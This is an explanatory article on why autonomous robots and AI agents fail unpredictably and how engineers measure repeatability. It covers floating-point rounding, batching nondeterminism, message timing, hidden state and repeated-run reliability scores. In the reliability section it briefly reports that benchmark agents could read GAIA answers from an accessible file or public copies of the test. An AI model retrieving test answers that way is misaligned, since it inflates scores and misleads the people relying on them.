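# Unpredictable behaviour in autonomous devices and the problem of showing that a failure will not recur

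## What it means for an autonomous system to fail unpredictably

An autonomous system is a machine or program that senses its surroundings, decides what to do and acts without a person approving each action. Driverless cars, delivery robots and drones are autonomous devices because they have physical bodies. Software agents act on files, accounts and web pages. Any of these systems can take an unwanted action, meaning one that the operator or the rules did not allow, whether or not it caused harm. Sometimes a system does this once, then behaves correctly when engineers recreate the situation. The operator must then decide whether to keep it running, often with very little evidence.

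### A robot that crosses on red once

In a hypothetical case, a delivery robot reaches a crossing on its usual route and rolls into the road while the signal is red. A cyclist brakes hard, and nobody is hurt. The next day, engineers bring the robot back to the same kerb and send it towards the red light fifty times, and it stops every time.

A *fault* is a lasting defect in design, training, code or hardware that makes a failure possible. A *trigger* is the set of conditions under which the fault produces a failure, and a *failure* is a departure from what the system was meant to do. Suppose a robot rolls into the road because its vision software misreads a red lamp when low sun strikes the lens and a parked bus hides the second signal. The failure is rolling into the road, and the trigger is the combination of the sun and the bus. The fault is the weakness in the software, which was present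 on every earlier trip.

A *recurrence* is a later failure that fits the same description, whether or not it has the same cause. If the robot crosses on red again in December because its braking program hangs, that is a recurrence, even if the engineers fixed the vision software in November.

These definitions stay close to those in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, published by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues in 2004. The paper adds a step between fault and failure called an *error*, a wrong internal state that may or may not reach the outside world. If a robot misreads the lamp while it is waiting for a customer, it has made an error but no failure follows. The paper also defines a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error. This is a useful warning that although witnesses can see a failure, somebody has to infer the fault and may infer the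 wrong one.

### Three meanings of "unpredictable"

The International Committee of the Red Cross recommended in 2021 that states expressly rule out unpredictable autonomous weapons. In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues objected that such a ban is hard to apply because predictability is a spectrum with no obvious cutoff. They added that a machine's hardware and software limit what it can do. A delivery robot held to walking pace, for example, may surprise its owner, but only within those limits.

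The word has a further problem: people use it for quite different conditions. At least three of them fit the robot's fifty correct stops.

The robot may behave randomly, perhaps because its program draws a random number when choosing between plans or because camera noise tips a close decision. Engineers call a system nondeterministic when it gives different outputs for what is, as far as anyone can record, the same input. If the robot had a one in a thousand chance of running any red light, it would still stop correctly fifty times in a row about 95 per cent of the time. Searching for what was special about that October afternoon would therefore find nothing. The sensible remedy is to estimate the failure rate and reduce it, by removing the random element or by adding an independent check that would have to fail at the same moment.

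A system can also be unpredictable even when it follows fixed rules exactly. Turing (1950) described a small program he had put on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage. Given one sixteen-figure number, it returned another within two seconds. The program involved no chance, yet Turing defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict the answer to an untried number. In the robot's case, a difference of a few centimetres in where it stopped might have changed the image enough to change the decision, so the fifty trials were never true repeats. For such systems, engineers need to run the system on a great many slight variations of the situation, usually in simulation, or simplify it. They can also narrow its operating domain (the places, times and conditions in which it may act on its own).

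The remaining possibility is that the behaviour is regular but the observers lack the data to see the pattern. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine of the 1980s, is a well-documented case. It was not autonomous, since an operator started each treatment, but its software controlled the beam. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes two overdoses at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas. On 21 March 1986 the operator typed "x" for X-ray, corrected it to "e" for electron and switched on the beam. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54", which the centre's manuals did not explain. The patient had received a massive overdose and died five months later. Two engineers from the manufacturer, AECL, tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce the malfunction. The centre put it back into service on 7 April. Four days later the same operator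 made the same correction, and a second patient received a fatal overdose.

The centre's physicist and the operator then worked at the console until they could reproduce the message at will. It appeared when the operator edited the prescription so quickly that one part of the program did not register the change while another part acted on it. AECL's engineer could not reproduce the error until the physicist explained how fast to type.

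An older model, the Therac-20, contained the same fault. At a teaching centre in Chicago, its fuses and breakers could trip three times in a week and then give no trouble for months. The physicist there noticed that the bad weeks came when a new class of students started, and traced the trips to the unusual ways in which beginners edited the settings. Separate protective circuits kept the beam off, so the fault was only a nuisance. The trips would have seemed unpredictable to anyone who didn't know the class timetable. In such a case, a better record of what people and machine were doing is more useful than further trials by a slow typist, which would have added nothing.

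### Where the categories blur

Specialists call chance variation *aleatory* uncertainty and missing knowledge *epistemic* uncertainty. A coin toss is the standard example of chance, yet someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result with better than even odds. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives this example and concludes that the two terms are unambiguous only within a chosen model. Gansch and Adee (2023), in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, made the same point for automated driving with an imaginary universe of two planets. The planets can be soundly modelled either with Newton's laws, which give every future position exactly, or from logged sightings alone, which give the probability of finding a planet in each region.

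Whether a failure looks random to an investigator depends partly on what was logged. If a robot fails when the sun is at a certain angle, its failures will seem random until somebody records that angle.

Gansch and Adee added a category, *ontological* uncertainty, for relevant things that nobody has thought of. In their example, a third planet appears and both models fail. Redundant sensors can cope with known weaknesses, but engineers can hardly design them around a factor they never imagined. For such factors, Gansch and Adee recommended watching the system in the field and updating it instead. They also advised engineers to put prevention first by keeping architectures simple and restricting the operating domain.

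Specialists define epistemic uncertainty in conflicting ways. Suppose the evidence about the robot leaves two possible explanations, sun on the lens or a program hang, which predict different results in the next trial. *Position* (2025), a critical review of uncertainty terms written with language-model agents in mind, shows that some definitions would assign this case almost no epistemic uncertainty because so few explanations remain, while others would assign it a great deal because the explanations disagree. A manufacturer's assurance that the remaining uncertainty is low therefore means little unless the manufacturer specifies the definition used.

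How predictably a system fails is a separate question from how often it fails. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates this with six imaginary driving systems that all have the same expected success, 62.5 per cent, but whose failures are easier to anticipate in some than in others. If a robot fails only in heavy rain, an operator can keep it indoors when it rains heavily. If it fails at the same rate but with no visible pattern, the operator can't tell which conditions to avoid.

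### Bohrbugs, Heisenbugs and Mandelbugs

Programmers dealt with unpredictable failures long before machines learned from data. In *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, Gray (1985) studied failures in the fault-tolerant computers that his employer, Tandem, sold to customers who needed them to keep running. He divided software faults into two kinds. *Bohrbugs*, named after the solid atom in Niels Bohr's model, cause a failure every time and are easy to find. *Heisenbugs* disappear when someone looks for them, sometimes because looking changes the conditions that trigger them.

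Gray conjectured that most faults left in mature software are elusive, because reviews and testing have already removed the others. To check, he examined the error logs of one program, a print spooler, on several dozen systems. The spooler ran as pairs of processes. When one process detected a fault, it stopped and its partner retried the operation. If the partner failed too, Gray counted the fault as a Bohrbug. He found one Bohrbug among 132 faults.

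That evidence comes from a single program and shows only whether an immediate retry worked, not how soon the same fault would cause another failure. But the reasoning behind the conjecture carries over well, and Avižienis and colleagues likewise held that most design faults remaining in large, complex software are elusive. The reasoning also makes the robot's fifty stops less reassuring. If the company tested the robot properly before release, it had already removed most of the faults that fifty trials at a kerb would expose.

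Gray regarded elusive faults as good news because a computer can simply retry a failed transaction. An autonomous device often cannot recover this way, because it has already acted on the faulty decision by the time it can make another. For example, a robot that wrongly decides to cross a road is already in the road when it next gets to decide.

Michael Grottke and Kishor Trivedi favour a broader term, *Mandelbug*, after the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot. *Rethinking Software Fault Tolerance* (Trivedi, Grottke and Lopez, 2024) defines a Mandelbug as a fault whose activation, or whose path from error to failure, depends on the environment in which the program runs, such as the operating system or the timing of other programs. The fault may not cause a failure on a given run, even if nobody has disturbed the program. Engineers can often deal with the resulting failures by changing the environment,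 without fixing the fault.

Some Mandelbugs are ageing-related, meaning that the program becomes more likely to fail the longer it runs. The Patriot missile-defence system had one, which caused a timing error that grew with the hours since the last restart. In February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers. A restart would have reset the clock, but it would also have hidden the fault from anyone who tested the system just afterwards.

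### What learned components add

In all these cases an engineer could eventually identify a piece of code and correct it. A neural network, which learns its behaviour from examples, has no such piece of code. Its behaviour depends on the training data and training settings, and is stored in numerical weights that, according to *Bugs in Machine Learning-based Systems* (2022), people can hardly debug. After two crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot in 2016, the driverless-car engineer Karl Iagnemma described the output of a fully learned driving system as "a fairly inscrutable function" in MIT Technology Review's *If a Driverless Car Goes Bad We May Never Know Why*. The same article said it was hard, though not impossible, to find which feature of an image caused a mistake. That seems fairer than the roboticist Alan Winfield's claim, in Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 1* (2017), that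 it is impossible to read a network's reasons from its internal structure.

Ordinary code still surrounds the learned part, and the two can fail together. *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (2026) sorts bugs in the software that connects language models to tools. Model settings were the most frequent trigger, involved in 88 of the bugs. Other bugs appeared when a model returned an unusual reply that the surrounding program could not handle, such as a badly formed string of data. Such a fault is in ordinary code and may be easy to repair, but the model output that triggers it may appear only occasionally.

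Winfield's stronger point was that established safety assurance assumes a certified system will never change, so a system that keeps learning invalidates its own certificate. Many deployed systems do not learn while they work, but their makers often replace the model, which creates much the same difficulty. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, treat retraining or a change of policy as a repair, and hold that evidence expires when the model, the data it consults or its tools change. If the robot's maker sends out a new model a week after the fifty trials, those trials are evidence only about the old model. The new model may lack the old fault or have it in a slightly different form, and engineers who have not yet found the trigger have no simple way to tell.

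### Three questions

After a failure of this kind, people want to know what happened, what would make it happen again, and how likely that is. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. At Tyler, the physicist found the trigger, but Leveson and Turner concluded that nobody can determine the exact dose each victim received. Reproduction (finding conditions that bring the failure back) is also different from avoidance (finding a change that stops it).

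People are most prone to overconfidence when they estimate how likely a failure is. After a Therac-25 overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL modified the machines and claimed an improvement in safety of "at least five orders of magnitude". Three months later, a patient at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn. The staff did not suspect the machine, partly because of that figure. Pan and colleagues want anyone making a reliability claim to first define the failure, state the operating conditions and provide evidence. They also insist on counting exposure, the number of miles, hours, tasks or encounters in which the failure could have happened, because a failure rate cannot be calculated from incidents alone.

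Several kinds of evidence help answer the three questions. Knowledge of mechanisms, including numerical and timing effects inside the computer, narrows the list of possible causes. Repeated-run experiments measure run-to-run consistency, the degree to which repeated attempts at the same task end the same way. If the records are good enough, engineers can reconstruct a single failure in simulation and test possible triggers one at a time. Accident investigators can gather physical traces, testimony and company documents, and may establish what happened even when nobody can reproduce it. Engineers can also use the statistics of rare events to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate from a period of trouble-free operation. Fleet records from before and after a remedy, the change meant to stop a failure from recurring, can show whether that kind of failure became rarer in service, provided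 that somebody recorded how much the devices were used in both periods.

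## Why the same system can act differently in the same situation

When engineers bring the delivery robot back to the kerb, they can match only the conditions they know about, such as the place, the light and the software version. The robot's decision may also depend on random numbers, rounding, the timing of messages and stored data that nobody recorded. Most of the detailed measurements of these effects come from large language models, because researchers can send a model exactly the same text a thousand times but can't repeat a street scene exactly. Robots also run neural networks on parallel processors, so the same arithmetic applies to them, though the figures may differ.

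### Deliberate randomness

A language model writes one *token*, a word or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the surrounding software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Developers usually restrict the draw. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes one common method, top-p sampling. The software keeps only the most probable tokens, up to a combined probability of typically 0.99 or 0.999. A setting called *temperature* controls how strongly the draw favours more probable tokens. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable one.

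Some robots' actions also depend on random numbers. Two popular kinds of control network, diffusion and flow-matching policies, start from a list of random numbers, normally a new one for each action, and refine it in stages into a movement. In *You've Got a Golden Ticket*, Patil, Biza and colleagues (2026) replaced the new lists with a single fixed one, found by trial and error, without changing the network. The fixed list did better than new lists on 46 of 51 tasks, in one simulated case by 79 percentage points. In a simulated task with three rows of obstacles to get past, 300 different lists produced many different routes. The random numbers alone can therefore determine whether a robot succeeds, and an investigator needs a record of them to reconstruct a failure.

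Engineers can log the random numbers, or fix the *seed*, the starting value from which a computer generates them. Even then, the system often doesn't repeat its behaviour exactly.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most fractional numbers in *floating-point* form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and a separate exponent for the size. The computer rounds the result of every addition to fit this form, so the order of the additions can change the answer. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it works from the left, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,004 again, which again rounds to 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and the exact total of 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

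The order of addition also affects results in the number formats that AI models use. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a common 16-bit format. Adding the two small numbers first gives about 1.008, while including the 1 in the first addition gives exactly 1. In the 32-bit format FP32, both orders give the same result for these numbers, but not for some others.

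Such a small error matters when two options are almost tied. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, a model running at temperature zero gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. In another run with the same prompt, "have" was at 46.65 per cent and "know" at 46.64 per cent. The software chose a different word in each run, and the two answers differed from that point on.

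Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero under 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size (how many requests the machine handles together). One small reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation across the combinations of about 9 percentage points in BF16 (a 16-bit number format) and zero in FP32 (a 32-bit format). Its answers also varied in length by thousands of tokens. The two models that did not write out long chains of reasoning varied much less, probably in part because a shorter answer contains fewer near-ties between possible next tokens.

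### How other users' requests change the answer

Rounding explains why the order of addition matters, but not why the order would change between runs on the same machine. Some programs for graphics processors (GPUs) add numbers as the processor's many cores finish, which happens in an unpredictable sequence. Yuan and colleagues gave this popular explanation for the changing order, but in September 2025 Horace He argued in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that it was mostly wrong. The programs that a language model normally uses to produce text do not add numbers this way. A thousand repeats of the same large matrix multiplication on a GPU gave identical results down to the last bit.

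According to Thinking Machines, the cause is *batching*. A server collects requests from several users and processes them together, because a GPU is inefficient when it has too little work. Kernels, the small programs that run on the GPU, divide the work differently depending on the batch size. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *CoRun* with a request that needs the sum of four numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, on a chip with two processing units. If the request is alone, one unit computes *a* + *b* while the other computes *c* + *d*, and the kernel then adds the two partial sums. If four requests arrive together, there is enough work to give each unit whole requests, so one unit adds *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* from left to right. This change in the order of addition can change the rounding.

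This process is deterministic, so the server would return the same answers if it received the same requests grouped in the same way. But a user cannot see or control what other people are sending, so to the user the answer changes for no apparent reason. The same would apply to a robot that sent its camera images to a shared server.

Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model returned 80 different answers of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where they gave Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

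Both continuations are harmless. If the runs were independent, fifty repeats, like the fifty trials at the kerb, would miss the rarer continuation about two times in three. But the runs may not be independent, because which continuation appears depends on the server's load. A tester who worked at night, when the server was quiet, might never see the rarer one.

Thinking Machines made the kernels *batch-invariant*, so that they add the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the size of the batch. For matrix multiplication, the simplest method is to divide the work in the same way for every batch, which reduced the speed of that operation by about 20 per cent. Attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones, was harder to fix. Ordinary kernels often cut a long text into equal pieces according to how many processing units are free. The new kernel uses pieces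 of a fixed size, so a text of 1,000 tokens becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however busy the machine is. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

The repair slowed the server. In a speed test with a smaller model on one GPU, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version. An improved attention kernel cut this to 42 seconds, still about 60 per cent longer than normal. Zhao and colleagues found that batch-invariant kernels reduced the number of requests a busy server could handle by up to 74 per cent. Their faster method processes each prompt separately, then pads every later batch to one fixed size with dummy entries, so that the fast kernels always divide the work the same way. It handled between 15 and 324 per cent more work than the batch-invariant approach. *LLM-42* (2026) keeps the fast,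 variable calculation but checks it at intervals against a repeatable one, and goes back if the two results differ.

### Which choices rounding can tip

At temperature zero, a small numerical change affects the output only if it changes which token is most probable. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, therefore recorded the token probabilities. They ran each prompt 50 times alongside varying sets of other prompts, using several models on four types of processor. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied the most, while those close to 0 or 1 hardly changed. The pattern and size of the changes were similar for all the models and processors.

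The cause lies in the last step of the calculation. The model gives each token a score, and a formula called *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities. With only two tokens, scored *z*₁ and *z*₂, the probability of the first is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*z*₁ − *z*₂)).

Fu and colleagues found that rounding disturbed the scores by similar amounts whatever the probability. If rounding raises the difference *z*₁ − *z*₂ by 0.1, a token at 50 per cent moves to 52.5 per cent, but a token at 99 per cent moves only to 99.1. Rounding therefore mostly affects close choices between tokens. These are a minority. Among the ten most likely tokens at each step, roughly 90 per cent of the probabilities varied by less than a hundredth of a percentage point over the 50 runs.

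These shifts matter more once sampling is on, because they can change which token is chosen even when the top tokens are not nearly tied. For example, the software might draw a number between 0 and 1 and take the first token if the number is below that token's probability. With a fixed seed, it draws the same number in both runs, say 0.51. If the first token's probability is 0.50 in one run and 0.525 in the other, the software takes different tokens despite having the same prompt and seed, so saving the seed is not enough to replay a failure.

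Rounding should not make a sampled system much more erratic overall. A move from 50 to 52.5 per cent is small beside the randomness of the draw itself, and if the shifts go both ways they will largely cancel over many runs. Fu and colleagues measured probabilities and did not count how often sampled answers changed. They suggest looking for contested choices in the probabilities from a single run, which is quicker than repeating the run many times.

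### Timing between programs

A robot usually runs many programs at once, with one reading the camera, another estimating position and another planning the route. Many robots connect these programs with the Robot Operating System, ROS 2, in which programs publish messages and other programs react when the messages arrive. ROS 2 does not guarantee the order of those reactions.

*Deterministic Execution of ROS 2 Applications via Lingua Franca* (Teper, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows the problem with four programs. Program A sends messages to B and C at the same moment, and each processes its message and sends a result to D. If B finishes first, D handles B's result before C's, but if the network delays B's message, D handles C's result first. The developers may have written D assuming that one particular result always arrives first. The paper cites earlier work on the driving software Autoware.Auto,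 where one program could receive a speed that didn't match the vehicle's direction. The Therac-25's fault also depended on timing.

They address this by giving each message a timestamp from a *logical* clock, which advances by fixed amounts however long the programs take. In the example, each link adds one millisecond of logical time, so both results reach D with the same timestamp and D handles them in an order set in advance. They cannot convert every ROS 2 program this way. For instance, if several programs publish on the same channel, the receiver can't tell which of them sent a message. In *One Behavior, Out of Order*, Huang, Khodabandeloo and colleagues (2026) reach a similar result by making every program read its inputs and release its outputs at set times.

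### Noise in what the system senses

Even a parked robot does not receive the same picture twice. The camera's electronics add slight random variation to every frame, and the light, the dust on the lens and the robot's exact position all change a little. In the mathematical model that specialists use for acting on incomplete information, a machine never has access to the true state of the world. It receives one of a range of possible observations, whose probabilities depend on that state. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) applies this model to agents built on language models.

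Suppose the delivery robot's software scores how green the lamp looks, and the robot crosses when the score exceeds 0.50. On an ordinary day a red lamp scores about 0.05, and noise doesn't change the decision. With low sun on the lens the score averages 0.45, and noise moves it by a few hundredths from frame to frame. The score usually stays below the threshold and the robot waits, but occasionally noise pushes it above 0.50 and the robot crosses on red. Requiring several frames to agree would help against this noise, but not against glare that affects all of them.

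Software agents have a comparable problem with text. Chattopadhayay and Halder point out that two records can support the same conclusion but differ in order or formatting, and a language model may act differently on them. When the record of a long task becomes too long for the model to read, the surrounding software cuts or summarises the older part, so two agents with the same screen may be working from different histories.

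### Memory nobody logged and changes nobody noticed

*Hidden state* is the engineering term for stored information that affects a system's behaviour but that an observer cannot see. The hours since a Patriot battery's last restart were hidden state. The history of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, shows that software agents have a good deal of it.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a change the company made in March 2026 to how the agent resumed a session that had been idle for more than an hour. The software was supposed to delete the agent's older reasoning once, to save time and money, but a bug made it delete reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. The agent kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its actions, and users complained that it was forgetful and made odd choices of tools. A tester who typed the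 same request in a fresh session would have found nothing wrong. Two unrelated experiments also hid the bug from Anthropic's staff, who needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

A hidden input can be as trivial as the date. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison of answers from different GPUs in which one model's standard template inserted the current date into every prompt. Tests that ran past midnight sent different text, which made the GPUs appear to disagree on up to 37.6 per cent of prompts in cases where they would not have disagreed at all with a fixed date.

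The system itself may also have changed between the failure and the test. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code telling the model to keep its replies short. It had passed several weeks of internal testing, but a broader evaluation later showed a 3 per cent drop in performance, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days after release. The model's weights had not changed, so a log that recorded only the model's name would not have shown the cause.

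Changes on the server can be harder still to detect from outside. In August 2025 a routing error sent 0.8 per cent of requests for one Claude model to servers set up for much longer texts. A routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic then raised the share to 16 per cent in the worst hour. During the same weeks, a compiler bug sometimes made the software discard the most probable token. Its effects depended on the batch size, the operations that ran before and after it, and whether debugging tools were switched on. It was a Heisenbug in Gray's terms, and the same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic could not reproduce the bug on one of the models it may have affected, but reversed the related code change there as a precaution.

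### How acting in a loop magnifies a small difference

An autonomous system acts, observes the result and acts again, so each action changes the input to the next decision. A program that answers one question and stops has no such loop and can give only one wrong answer. Language models also work in a loop, on a smaller scale, since every token they produce becomes part of the text from which they compute the next one.

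Suppose that two runs of a robot begin with a difference in position *d*₀, and that each decision increases the difference by 10 per cent. After *n* decisions the difference is

*d*ₙ = *d*₀ × 1.1ⁿ.

If a difference grows by 10% with each decision, one centimetre becomes about 1.2 metres after 50 decisions, since 1.1⁵⁰ is about 117. At ten decisions a second, this takes five seconds.

More precise measurement would delay the divergence only slightly. If engineers could reproduce the starting position to within a millimetre instead of a centimetre, the two runs would take about 24 more decisions, or 2.4 seconds, to drift the same distance apart.

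The 10 per cent growth is an assumption, and in many control loops differences shrink instead. A good steering controller, for example, pulls a vehicle back towards the middle of its lane. If each decision reduced the difference by 10 per cent, one centimetre would shrink to a twentieth of a millimetre over the same 50 decisions. Designers work hard to make differences shrink, which is why most small disturbances have no significant effect. Trouble is more likely when the system must choose between distinct actions, such as passing a parked van on the left or waiting behind it, because a tiny difference can then immediately put two runs on separate courses.

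Software agents often reach points where the same system could act differently. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) notes that an agent repairing a software project often takes more than 40 steps. If it misreads the instruction at the first step, nothing may look wrong until much later, when it gets stuck repeating itself. Developers may then be unable to tell whether the cause is a real defect, chance variation or something odd in the environment. Repeating whole tasks can show how often runs end differently, but the end result alone does not identify the step where they diverged.

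### Would deterministic computing solve the problem?

Engineers know how to remove several of these irregularities, so a manufacturer might promise to remove them all. It could fix the random seed, the order in which numbers are added and the order of messages, and record every sensor reading and all stored data. Engineers could then replay the recorded run, get the same wrong action each time and change one condition after another until it stopped, which is how simulation-based reconstruction works. Deterministic software also makes tests more informative, because a different result must come from something the tester changed.

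Even for a recorded run, the guarantee that Zhao and colleagues prove for their system holds only for the same model, settings, hardware, software and division of work among GPUs. Cooper and colleagues obtained bit-for-bit identical results from three generations of Nvidia GPU, but their guarantee covers only the model's linear layers, which account for most of the arithmetic.

The larger difficulty is that the robot will never meet exactly the recorded situation again, only similar ones, with the sun slightly lower or the bus half a metre further on. Determinism guarantees the same output only when the input is identical, so a slightly different input may produce a very different output. Turing's program on the Manchester computer was an early example of this.

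*Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (Jones, 2026) shows that a language model can behave this way too. Instead of choosing a token at each step, Jones fed the model an average of all the possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities, so the loop contained no random draw. Depending on the settings, the loop either settled into a repeating text or was *chaotic*, meaning that tiny differences kept growing. Jones then changed only how the computer grouped the requests into batches, which alters the rounding. The text changed in 173 of 192 chaotic loops but in only 7 of 192 repeating ones, even though the arithmetic used a very precise 64-bit format.

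*Numerical Instability and Chaos* (Islam, Villarreal and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of sensitivity within a single pass through the model. The researchers took an input for which the two leading tokens were almost tied and varied it in steps of a ten-billionth. The winning token changed between neighbouring points on the grid about 16 per cent of the time, forming hundreds of separate patches, so a test at one point could not reliably predict the result at the next. Away from ties the model was far more stable, and most of the tiny changes they tried had no effect.

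The two experiments show that a deterministic system can be unpredictable, but not how often a working system is in such a sensitive region. Islam and colleagues deliberately constructed their near-tie, and language models do not ordinarily write in a loop like Jones's.

Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, argue that forcing every run to be identical is the wrong aim. They would let an agent's runs vary inside a bounded workspace and let out only results that pass a fixed check. Two programs with different code can both pass if they behave correctly. This approach suits work that someone can inspect before it takes effect. Mandl and colleagues say that control may have to come before an action that cannot be undone, and a robot at a kerb has perhaps a tenth of a second for that.

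## What repeated-run experiments show

Rounding, message timing and sensor noise can make two runs differ, but how often they do so in a working system has to be measured. Researchers repeat the same task many times and count how often it ends the same way. Then they make one small change, such as rewording the request or moving an object, and count again. If the results shift more than they do between plain repeats, the system is sensitive to that change. The fifty trials at the kerb covered only the first half of such an experiment, because the engineers would also have had to repeat them after moving the parked bus or waiting for lower sun.

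### Scoring agreement between runs

Suppose an agent attempts each of *T* tasks several times, and let *p*ₜ be the share of its attempts at task *t* that succeed. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, define *outcome consistency* as

*C* = (1/*T*) × Σ (2*p*ₜ − 1)².

A task contributes 1 if every attempt ended the same way and 0 if exactly half of them succeeded. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten on every task scores (1.8 − 1)² = 0.64.

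The *all-of-k* measure, usually written pass^k, is the chance that *k* attempts at a task all succeed. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, it equals *p*ᵏ, so an agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time has a 43 per cent chance of eight successes in a row. Developers can instead report pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, which is 99.999999 per cent for the same agent over eight attempts. A company that lets the agent issue refunds unattended needs pass^k, because it relies on every attempt succeeding.

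An agent that fails every time gets a perfect consistency score, so the score means little without the success rate. This is deliberate, because an operator can plan around consistent failure. If two agents both succeed in 60 per cent of attempts, one that always solves the same tasks and always fails the rest scores 1, while one with a 60 per cent chance on every task scores 0.04.

The formula also scores erratic agents too high when there are few runs. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but five attempts cannot split evenly, and sometimes all five agree by luck. On average the formula adds 4*p*(1 − *p*)/*K* to the true value, where *K* is the number of attempts, so this agent averages about 0.2 with five attempts and 0.33 with three.

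### Fifteen models on two sets of tasks

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. The first, GAIA, has 165 questions that require searching the web, using files and reasoning in several steps. In the second, τ-bench, the model acts as an airline's customer-service clerk, talking to a simulated customer and changing bookings in a database. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the other 26.

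The protocol specified five runs of each task at temperature zero, to remove random sampling. Users cannot set the temperature of reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. Those models ran on their makers' default settings, and their results may have varied more for that reason.

Outcome consistency on GAIA ranged from 0.58 to 0.84, according to Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for that test. The least accurate of the 15 agents, which answered 12.9 per cent of the questions correctly, shared the top score with three agents that answered more than two-thirds correctly. The τ-bench results in Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the matching pages for GPT-5.2 and Claude 3 Haiku show the same thing in more detail:

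| Model | Successful attempts | Outcome consistency | Tasks with mixed results, of 26 | Telling successes from failures (0.5 = chance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.829 | 5 | 0.720 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.795 | 6 | 0.567 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.761 | 7 | 0.411 |

The fourth column can be calculated from the others. The figures must come from three attempts per task instead of the planned five, since a success rate of 79.5 per cent is 62 successes in 78 attempts and no whole number of successes in 130 gives that rate. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, must have failed all three attempts on at least 16 tasks, which accounts for most of its consistency. GPT-5.5 succeeded almost four times as often but had mixed results on only two fewer tasks. With so few attempts, a difference of one or two tasks could easily be luck.

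*New Paper*, a post about an earlier version of this research, gave lower figures for outcome consistency, from 30 to 75 per cent. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains that four readers then found a mistake in the formula. It overestimated the spread between runs and gave zero to every task without a unanimous result, so the old score was the share of tasks on which all the runs agreed. The team also discovered that agents could get the GAIA answers from an accessible file or from public copies of the test, and blocked access to both. An agent that finds the answers is right every time, so the leak could have inflated consistency as well as accuracy.

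Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability, a combined score for consistency, robustness and predictability, improved only a little. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to solve a task, so its runs vary more. The agents mostly chose the same kinds of action from run to run but took them in different orders, which makes it harder for an auditor to compare a failed run with a successful one.

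#### Changing the wording, the tools and the data

For the second half of the experiment, the researchers had another model reword each task in the manner of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. On GAIA, this made no difference to one agent but reduced another's accuracy by about a third. Accuracy fell less on τ-bench, probably because an airline clerk has only a few valid actions and a slight misreading still leads to one of them. The rewordings were not always equivalent to the originals. A sample question in the appendix asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and one rewording names Paris, which removes a step of reasoning.

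The researchers also made tools fail and renamed the fields in the data that agents received. Most agents coped well with both, but the test of failing tools was mild. The software triggered a fault in 20 per cent of calls, then automatically retried each failed call up to three times, with successive recovery chances of 30, 50 and 70 per cent. Only about one fault in ten, or 2 per cent of all calls, would therefore reach the agent as a lasting failure. High scores on this test show that agents can handle an occasional failed call, but not whether they can handle a long outage, such as a database that stays down all afternoon.

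#### Whether an agent can tell when it has failed

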